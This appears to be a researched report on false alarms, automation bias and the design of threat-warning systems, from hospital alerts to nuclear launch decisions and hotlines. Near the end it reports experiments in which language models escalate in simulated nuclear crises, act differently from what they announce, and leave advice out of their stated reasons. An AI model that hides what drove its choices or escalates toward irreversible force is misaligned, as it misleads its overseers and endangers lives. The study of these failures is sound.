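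The two results look inconsistent because one is calculated per patient and the other per prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated both for the second version at a Boston-area hospital group, which had not tuned it to local patients. They found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. A supplier can truthfully advertise the first figure, but the second is closer to what a nurse experiences. Buyers of a threat-flagging system should ask for both.

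### Tornadoes, computer networks and air traffic

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) analyzed casualty records from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

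JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People's impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real rate in their county, and the real rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. The casualty study has the advantage of measuring deaths rather than self-reported behaviour. But if residents don't know their local false-alarm rate, it is hard to see how that rate would change their behaviour, so some unmeasured difference between areas may explain part of the casualty study's result.

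Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computer networks for intruders, are closer to threat assessment. *99% False Positives* (2022), by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic, draws on interviews with 21 people who work in these centres. Many of the alarms that analysts dismissed were "benign triggers", in which the software had correctly detected an unusual action but an employee had a legitimate reason for it. To avoid these alarms, the software needs more information about the organisation, such as who is travelling that week, because better detection of unusual actions won't remove them.

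In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023), Lucas Layman and William Roden had one group review simulated alarms of which 50 percent were false, and another group review a set with 86 percent false. The second group worked 40 percent more slowly, and the precision of its verdicts was 47 percent lower, but it caught about the same share of real attacks. The fall in precision doesn't prove that attention slipped. An analyst who always confirms 80 percent of real alarms and 20 percent of false ones would see precision drop from 80 to 39 percent between the two sets, because the second contains fewer real attacks.

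Air traffic controllers also seem to cope well with false alarms. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. The alerts came from five American control centres, and 47 percent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to the true ones and no more likely to ignore them.

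This seems to be because controllers had often acted before the alert came. They watch the same aircraft on radar, so they can see a conflict developing and use the alert as a second opinion. A physician who gets a drug warning halfway through writing a prescription may have no comparable picture of the risk, and has to stop work to check. Giving operators the underlying evidence, and time to follow it, may protect them better than persuading them to trust the alarm.

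This protection may have a limit. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false. The American controllers' alerts were right about half the time, so their good record doesn't show that people would stay alert when nearly every alert is false.

### Israel in 1973 and 2023

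People can also tire of warnings from human analysts. In the best-known case, mentioned earlier, Israel had a costly false alarm in the spring of 1973, known as Blue-White, and then mobilised its reserves too late for the Egyptian and Syrian attack that October.

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, claimed credit for this in his memoir, *In Search of Identity*. He wrote that he staged preparations to make Israel mobilise for nothing, and he quoted Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, as saying that the expense had made him doubt the later signs. Sadat had an obvious interest in presenting the events as his plan. According to other accounts, Egypt seriously considered attacking in the spring but postponed it. If so, the spring warning was less wrong than it looked.

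Historians also dispute how much the spring alert mattered. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, put more weight on military intelligence's fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft to strike deep inside Israel. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), blames above all Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence. According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were working and had picked up nothing, when they were mostly switched off. Zeira has disputed such accusations. If Bar-Joseph is right, part of the failure was that leaders were wrongly reassured by the lack of warning from these devices.

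The spring alert probably made a mobilisation harder to argue for, but one false alarm should not have changed anyone's mind much. Suppose a general judges a source by its ten earlier warnings, five of which were right. One more false alarm lowers that record from 50 percent to 45 percent (5 in 11).

The Israeli army's own inquiries into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, published in early 2025, found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault across the border but considered it beyond the group's abilities. *The New York Times* reported that in July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. An outside panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, later judged several of the army's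 inquiries inadequate, so their account may be incomplete.

Repeated false alarms may have contributed to Israel's failure to anticipate the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. In the hours before the attack, dozens of Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza. The army and Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, later said that such cards had also been activated during earlier events. But the belief that Hamas was deterred seems to have done more harm. Suppose an officer thinks the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. That evidence raises the estimate to only about 1 percent. If the officer had started at 1 in 100, the same evidence would have raised it to about 50 percent.

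An intelligence service can ask a second team to recalculate the likelihood of a threat from a different starting probability, and can require officers to write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. Reducing false alarms would not correct a mistaken starting probability.

### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

The opposite failure appears in an experiment that put 113 people in roughly the position Petrov faced in 1983. They read about five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and had under two minutes to estimate the risk and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. Some also received advice that supposedly came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly reassuring, but the advice put the chance of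 a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious error in the first four | 9.1% |

A reliable record more than tripled the launch rate, but a single visible mistake removed the effect. The groups were small, so the first two percentages correspond to about 3 and 11 people. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident colonel, in which case the problem is advice in general rather than automation.

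Two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, took the same test ten times in each condition. Without advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the warning indicators as its reason and did not mention the advice. Both models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But the result is a good reason to ask an AI analyst for its own conclusion before showing it another's, and to be suspicious when its explanation doesn't mention the other system.

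In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent for those with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make staff more likely to defer to the system.

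Switching isn't always a mistake, though. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than chance. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system described as extensively tested.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier images, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following it and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

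Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were less credulous than the public but no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but so might the timing of the tests, which the public took in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, or the kind of person who chooses a military career.

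During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation used to leaving the system on its automatic settings. The software classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British inquiry, the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

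The Patriot crew had almost nothing to go on except the machine, so excessive trust in it only partly explains what happened. A more sceptical crew with the same equipment would still have had to guess. The crew badly needed an independent view of the traffic, which the controllers at the American centres had.

In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule telling operators to overrule the machine when in doubt would not have prevented this.

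### How far the experiments carry over

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did work like their own, and all four studies that found no bias had tested experts in that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

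However, wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers gave the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

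A real nuclear alarm would differ from the simulation in ways that could make officers either less or more likely to defer to the system. They would surely take more care over a real launch than volunteers do over an imaginary one, and no single duty officer could order it. But they would also be under far more stress, and they might have worked with the system for years without seeing it fail, whereas the volunteers had seen it succeed only four times. The experiments are decent evidence that a clean record encourages deference and that a visible error reduces it, but they don't measure how likely a real crew would be to follow a false warning.

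### A shift of 200 alerts

A graded alarm shows how likely the threat is instead of only sounding or staying silent, so operators can divide their time according to the risk.

Suppose an operator receives 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and two of them are real threats. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each alert. Suppose also that the operator recognises a real threat 30 percent of the time after one minute, 50 percent after 2.4 minutes, 80 percent after five and 95 percent after ten. If all the alerts look alike and get equal time, the operator finds one of the two threats on average.

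Now suppose the software merges 60 repeats into the alerts they duplicate, which leaves 140, and sorts these by score into three tiers.

| Tier | Alerts | Real threats, on average | Minutes for each alert | Real threats found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.52 |
| Amber | 40 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Grey | 80 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| All | 140 | 2.0 | 480 in total | 1.79 |

The operator now finds about 1.8 of the two threats in the same eight hours. Merging the repeats without sorting the rest would have raised the average only to about 1.2. Even in the red tier, 92 percent of the alerts are false, so the screen should show "about 8 percent" next to each one. An operator who sees only a red light may assume that the system has confirmed the threat.

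The gain depends on how accurate the score is. If the score were worthless and the threats fell evenly across the tiers, the operator would find about 1.1 threats, slightly fewer than with no tiers. If an adversary learned to keep both threats in the grey tier, the operator would find 0.6, fewer than with the original list.

Random checks can expose this. If the operator spends the full ten minutes on five randomly chosen grey alerts every shift, the checks take 45 extra minutes per shift. An adversary who always hides two threats among the grey alerts then has about a 90 percent chance of being caught within twenty shifts.

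Marilyn Paterno and colleagues, in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), compared a hospital that tiered its drug-interaction warnings by severity with one that used the same warnings without tiers. Clinicians accepted 29 percent of moderately severe warnings, which they could override, at the hospital with tiers and 10 percent at the one without. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100 percent and 34 percent, but this is weaker evidence because the tiered system did not let clinicians continue with the order after such a warning.

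### Fewer alerts, and fewer repeats

Managers can also cap the number of alerts each operator receives per shift and raise the alert threshold until the system stays within that cap. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital alerts, cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses were describing their own behaviour at a single point in time, so 20 isn't a proven limit, and each warning centre would have to find its own.

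Even after a large cut in the number of alerts, most of those left can be insignificant. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number by 75 percent, to 12 per admission, and acceptance improved. But only about 4 of the original 48 alerts were significant, so even if the redesign kept all of those, about two-thirds of the remaining alerts were still insignificant.

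A fixed limit on alerts is dangerous during a real attack, when the number of true alerts may suddenly triple. If the system hides every alert above the limit, it will hide the most during such an attack. Exceeding the limit should bring in more staff instead, and the display should always show how many alerts are waiting.

Merging repeated alerts looks like the safest way to reduce their number. In a study by Ancker and colleagues, about a quarter of reminders and nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year. Muting repeats is riskier. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated switching off a patient's sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first one, the model's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing, because early false alerts silenced later ones nearer the onset of sepsis. A threat system should therefore add repeats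 to the existing alert and bring it back to the operator's attention when the score rises or a different sensor detects something.

### Feedback and training

Feedback on outcomes is less effective than one might expect at teaching operators how much to trust an alert. The sixty students who searched for the digit 3 learned after every image whether they had been right, yet every group would have done better by obeying the cue. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were but kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment.

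In real work, feedback also tends to be one-sided. Officers usually learn whether an alert was false if they investigate it, but they may never hear about one they dismiss, so on most shifts they learn that dismissing alerts does no harm. The reviews of dismissed flags described earlier can correct this, but only if the results reach the people who dismissed them. Operators should also hear about real threats they caught, since these are rare enough to forget.

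Operators' training can include machine errors. The nuclear simulation suggests that one striking failure may be enough to restore people's judgment, at least for a few minutes. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested a similar method on 24 people running a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Participants who had seen the diagnostic aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some still did not check enough.

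An instructor who shows only the machine's failures may produce a crew like that of the *Vincennes*. Exercises should therefore include cases in which the machine is right and the crew's first impression is wrong, and instructors should score crews both on accepting the machine's errors and on rejecting its correct readings. They should also repeat the exercises, because neither experiment established how long the effect lasts.

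### Judging before looking

Operators can also record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice more than explanations of the advice did, though they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so managers who choose software by staff preference may pick a less effective design.

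In the aircraft experiments, too, participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Their error rates may therefore be lower than those of operators who see the machine's advice first, as many do at work.

Recording the first judgment also stops the operator from copying the machine's errors, so the two answers can count as separate checks. A supervisor with both original answers can track how often they disagree and which one turns out to be right.

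Missile warning officers have no time to write an assessment, but they can press one of three keys (attack, fault or unsure) before the combined score appears. If an officer's answer differs from the score, the spoken report should include both.

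## Choosing responses that can be undone

Even a careful operator will sometimes pass on a false alarm, and the harm depends on what the organisation allows the alarm to trigger. In February 2026 a party balloon may have led to the closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, a city of nearly 700,000 people.

Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who said that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fire a high-energy laser at what looked like a drug cartel's drone, and that the target now appeared to be a mylar balloon. Late on 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian air-safety agency, ordered the El Paso airspace closed for ten days. It lifted the closure after 7 hours and 24 minutes, according to Flightradar24's *FAA closes El Paso airspace* (2026). Airlines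 cancelled 14 flights, and some medical evacuation flights diverted to another city.

The evidence that the object was a balloon is thin. One of two sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) also called it a balloon, but that source could be the same official. OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser did not hit a target, and the Trump administration blamed a cartel drone.

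The link between the laser and the closure is better supported. Duckworth (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, wrote to three inspectors general that the FAA blamed the closure on the Pentagon's failure to supply data for a safety assessment. A Pentagon nominee replied that the two sides had coordinated for 14 months and that the FAA's approval wasn't required.

On 26 February the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. Lawmakers said the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). The FAA closed more airspace, and it and the Pentagon then arranged joint safety tests.

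If a flag had only pointed a camera at the balloon, the mistake would have done almost no harm. But there is a case for the laser. A homeland security official told Congress that sensors had detected more than 27,000 drones close to the border in the second half of 2024, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That is about 150 a day, so an unidentified object there may well be a drone. In September, military officials credited a laser with bringing down 11 drones in under two weeks, while drone activity fell by 75 percent (CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). Those figures come from the weapon's operators and cover a short period, but they support keeping the laser, though not firing it before asking CBP whether the drone is its own.

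### Ranking the responses

The harm a response does if the alarm is false depends largely on whether the response can be undone, whether the adversary can see it, how much time it gains, and who must authorise it. The table ranks six responses by the first three factors.

| Response | Can it be undone? | Can the adversary see it? | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more evidence | Nothing to undo | Rarely | None, but it may end the alarm |
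| Protect people and forces quietly | Within an hour or so | Perhaps | Minutes, because less is at risk |
| Ask the other side | Only by a second message | Yes, by design | None, but the answer may help |
| Raise a visible alert | Forces can stand down, but the rival may not | Yes | Hours, if forces become harder to destroy |
| Intercept or board | Partly | Yes | Little |
| Use force | No | Yes | None, unless it stops an attack |

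A step is fully undone only when its effects are undone too. Bomber crews who start their engines, as they did in June 1980, can switch them off again, but a rival who has seen them may stay on alert for days. Quiet steps are also risky, because a rival who discovers them may suspect a concealed attack, and they can't deter a real attacker as a visible alert can.

In November 1983, during a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, recommended against raising American readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision" (quoted in Sankaran, 2019, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*). Perroots could still have recommended an alert an hour later, but an alert would have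 been hard to take back once Soviet officers had seen it.

The next table turns the ranking into a series of rules with illustrative probabilities. Most of these come from the earlier examples, where the escalation term in the cost rule raised the threshold for riskier steps. The 10 percent for asking the other side is a guess, based on the risk that asking could reveal what the sensors can see or sound like an accusation.

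| Response | Act when the probability exceeds | Confirmation | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more evidence | Any flag | None | Duty officer |
| Protect quietly | 2% | Operator rules out test data and known faults | Watch commander |
| Ask the other side | 10% | Sensor site stands by its reading | Head of government or a named deputy |
| Raise a visible alert | 70% | A different kind of sensor agrees | Defence minister or senior commander |
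| Intercept or board | 90% | A person checks the original evidence, and an independent source supports it | Defence minister |
| Use force | 99% | All of the above, and no friendly or civilian agency owns the target | Head of government, except in self-defence |

Each organisation has to work out its own figures. If a missile is about to hit a crowded barracks, firing may prevent enough harm to justify a lower threshold. The order of the responses can change too. A government with a trusted hotline might use it to ask about a warning before alerting anyone else.

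Each step above the first should lapse after a fixed time unless somebody renews it. Otherwise an alert may continue because no one is sure who has the authority to end it.

### One alarm, up and down the ladder

Suppose that, in a tense month, a coastal radar flags a fast, low object 300 kilometres from a naval base. At 800 kilometres an hour, it will reach the base in about 22 minutes. Before the flag, the odds that such an object was a cruise missile were 1 to 1,000. The radar is 50 times as likely to raise this flag when the object is a missile as when it is something else.

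| Minute | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a missile | Highest response allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Radar flag | 50 | 5% | Protect quietly |
| 2 | No flight plan or transponder signal matches | 5 | 20% | Ask the other side |
| 5 | A ship's infrared camera detects a jet engine | 6 | 60% | Ask the other side |
| 9 | The other government denies a launch | 0.8 | 55% | Ask the other side |
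| 11 | A fighter pilot already on patrol sees a business jet | 0.001 | 0.1% | Collect more evidence |

By minute 5, the base has sent its sailors to shelters and its government has sent the other government a question. The denial at minute 9 barely changes the probability, because an attacker would probably deny it too. At minute 11, the sailors come out and their government tells the other government what the object was. If the base had used a single alarm that automatically dispersed its aircraft at a probability of 50 percent, the aircraft would have taken off at minute 5, and the other government would have seen them leave while it was still writing its reply.

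The ladder can leave the base exposed to a real attack. If clouds had hidden the object from the pilot, the probability would have stayed at 55 percent and the rules would not have allowed the base to fire, except in self-defence. If the object had then turned out to be a missile, shelters would have saved some of the sailors but not the ships. A commander who might have to use the self-defence exception needs to know in advance what it permits.

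### Launching before the warheads land

The hardest decision at the top of the ladder is whether to launch nuclear missiles on warning, before the attacker's warheads arrive. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, trace the American version, called launch under attack, to 1979, when officials feared that a Soviet strike could destroy the country's Minuteman missiles in their silos. Planners allowed five minutes for the launch, which left about 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and decide.

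The argument for keeping the option to launch before the warheads arrive is about deterrence more than revenge. An attacker that expects to destroy the missiles in their silos might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. If the missiles may already be gone, the attacker can't count on disarming its victim. The option can deter an attack even if no president would ever use it, and if a country gave it up, a rival would know exactly how long it had. Waiting could also leave nobody alive with the authority to respond, or no working line for giving the order. The argument is stronger for a country without submarines at sea.

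Those who favor waiting argue that a country with submarines at sea loses little by holding its fire. The first explosions would also rule out a false alarm caused by a satellite mistaking sunlight for a rocket. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of US silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also note that many Russian silos would by then be empty, leaving the United States fewer targets. That calculation concerns Russia, and China's growing arsenal could change it.

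Waiting seems the better policy for a country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike, because it can still retaliate after an attack but can't undo a mistaken launch. Fred Iklé, a former Pentagon official whom Sankaran quotes, thought anyone who promised a totally safe launch-on-warning system was a fool. But waiting works only if the command system survives along with the submarines, and outsiders can't easily verify that it would.

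The retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed a compromise called "decide under attack" to solve the command problem. The president could respond to a warning with a delayed order, which forces would carry out later even if the president had died or communications had failed. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. Falcone and colleagues argue that this removes the pressure to decide before the evidence is in. They concede that an enemy might fake an attack on several sensors at once, wait for the delayed order, and then cut communications, but they answer that more channels would still work if no real warheads had landed.

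A president may also be more willing to give an order that can be cancelled. Suppose presidents would order an immediate launch in one of every 1,000 false alarms that reached them, but a delayed launch in one of every ten. If cancellation failed 1 percent of the time, both policies would cause a mistaken launch once in 1,000 such alarms. The delayed order would be safer only if cancellation failed less often, so engineers would have to test cancellation as thoroughly as the launch order. Requiring a second order to confirm the launch would avoid this danger, but it would bring back the original problem that the president might be killed before giving it.

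### Telling the other side

A government that has reacted to a false alarm needs to explain itself before its rival reacts in turn. The Washington–Moscow hotline, which used teletype circuits in 1977, was built for such messages. *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (Department of Defense, 1977) estimates that the Pentagon could transmit a two- or three-sentence message within five minutes of the president's approving it in an emergency conference. Translating an incoming message had typically taken about ten minutes. If Moscow worked at the same speed, one question and one answer would take about half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

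In September 1976 the two governments agreed on a faster method. Each would hold the full text of six messages, so the sender needed to transmit only a code word and a number.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear explosion |
| ATOM 222 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects; please clarify |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with our warning systems or their communications; please clarify |
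| ATOM 444 | An unarmed missile has gone off course towards or beyond our border |
| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident; please clarify, so that we don't misread your actions |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred; we are telling you so that you don't misread our actions |

The codes saved time on drafting and translation in an emergency, but any details still had to follow in ordinary language. None of the six plainly meant "our computer raised a false alarm, and our aircraft are about to land", though ATOM 666 came closest. The agreement took effect in March 1977, so it was in force during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The National Security Archive thinks it may have remained entirely secret until 2013. The two command centres could still have used it, but the secrecy kept outsiders from asking whether they had.

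Advance notice of a launch can prevent an alarm. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least a day ahead, through offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These offices are meant for routine notices, not for managing crises. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) argue that they have still been useful as a channel that stayed open while other contacts became sparse, but admit that this contribution is hard to measure. A notice also has to reach the person watching the radar, which probably did not happen with the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

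A communication channel helps only if officials use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistani officials complained that India hadn't told them immediately, and India publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

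The clearest public confirmation that an emergency channel works in 2026 is for the one between Russia and NATO, and it comes only from the Russian side. In October the Russian state outlet RT quoted a deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, as saying that the channel works and that they use it when necessary. Public evidence is much weaker on how well the Washington–Moscow hotline, the risk reduction centres and the American–Chinese military lines would work in a crisis this year. Murphy (2026), in *Lost Signals*, asks whether leaders can still trust hotlines as new technologies threaten them. Governments could answer part of that question by publishing the date of each line's last successful test, which would reveal little to an attacker.

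### Should the system that flags also recommend?

A model that can assess an alarm can also suggest a response, and it might find a quiet precaution that a tired officer has overlooked. But in the nuclear simulation described in the previous section, people launched more often when a previously reliable AI told them to. Researchers have also tested what language models choose when the models make the decisions themselves.

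In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In another study that year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive and depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

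*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew the change was accidental.

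| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose strategic war once. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's cases to the accident rule, which pushed already extreme choices to the maximum, although some of the paper's footnotes describe these two cases as choices. No model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of moves.

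For warning systems, the effect of deadlines matters most. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in open-ended games and every time in games with a deadline. A missile alarm always has a deadline, so a model that recommends restraint in a test without one may recommend something very different in the few minutes a real alarm allows.

These rates are poor forecasts of what a real government would do, or even of what these models would advise one to do. The players commanded imaginary states, one of which had a leader described as tolerant of risk, and no real lives were at stake. Every game produced a winner, which rewards a player for not giving way. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. No humans played for comparison. Each model played at most 14 sides across all the games, so Claude's record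 of no strategic wars is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 percent. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Even so, the games are good evidence that a model's advice can change sharply with the framing, and this is harder to notice in a recommendation than in a probability. It is safer for the AI analyst to estimate the probability and for ordinary software to look up which responses the ladder allows. People would then have chosen the responses beforehand, in calm conditions. The system could carry out the lowest rung automatically, for example by pointing another sensor at the object, because little can go wrong if the flag is false.

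### An AI that argues the alarm is false

Sankaran proposes almost the opposite role for AI. When everyone fears an attack, an algorithm would look for evidence that none is happening and present the case for restraint. It would learn from past false alarms and warning failures. Some of the parts already exist or are under development. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software by the defence company Northrop Grumman that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks, and suggests that AI could also spot the odd readings of a failing sensor.

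An advocate that always argues that the alarm is false is informative only if it argues better when the alarm really is false. Suppose it finds a specific innocent explanation, such as a faulty circuit, in 90 percent of false alarms but also in 30 percent of real attacks. If the probability of an attack was 50 percent, finding an explanation lowers it to 25 percent, and failing to find one raises it to about 88 percent. Officers would therefore need to know when the advocate fails to find an explanation as well as when it finds one.

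There are few past false alarms to learn from, and an attacker could try to make a real attack look like one of them. Testers should therefore run the advocate on simulated attacks and count how often it leads officers to dismiss a correct warning. With that check, the idea seems worth pursuing, because wrongly arguing for one more phone call usually does far less damage than wrongly arguing for a launch.

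### What human control leaves open

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American law passed the following month supports the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Russia joined neither statement.

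On 19 November 2026, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The four-point declaration in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) does not mention AI, human control, warning systems or hotlines. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

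The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision but not the warning that leads to it. The three-power promise of 2022 goes further, because "informing" a decision plausibly includes warning. But it does not specify what the person involved must be able to see or do, so an officer who presses "confirm" beneath an AI system's conclusion might satisfy it. Agahi notes that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats.

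An officer's approval makes an attack much more likely to be real only if it rests on new evidence. Suppose a system puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent, and an officer with a separate line to the radar sites approves 95 percent of real alarms and 10 percent of false ones. That officer's approval raises the probability to about 90 percent. An officer who sees only the system's own screen might approve 99 percent of real alarms and 95 percent of false ones. That officer's approval raises the probability to just 51 percent. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran cites, made a similar point about presidents, who may end up simply endorsing what the sensors report.

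Lack of time has much the same effect, because an officer with a separate telephone line but only ninety seconds may not get an answer. Adding more approvers doesn't help if they are all reading the same score. A stronger commitment would guarantee the approver at least one source that bypasses the AI system, enough time to consult it, and the authority to say no without first proving the system wrong. If the flight time is too short for that, the commitment would have to rule out any irreversible response based on warning alone.
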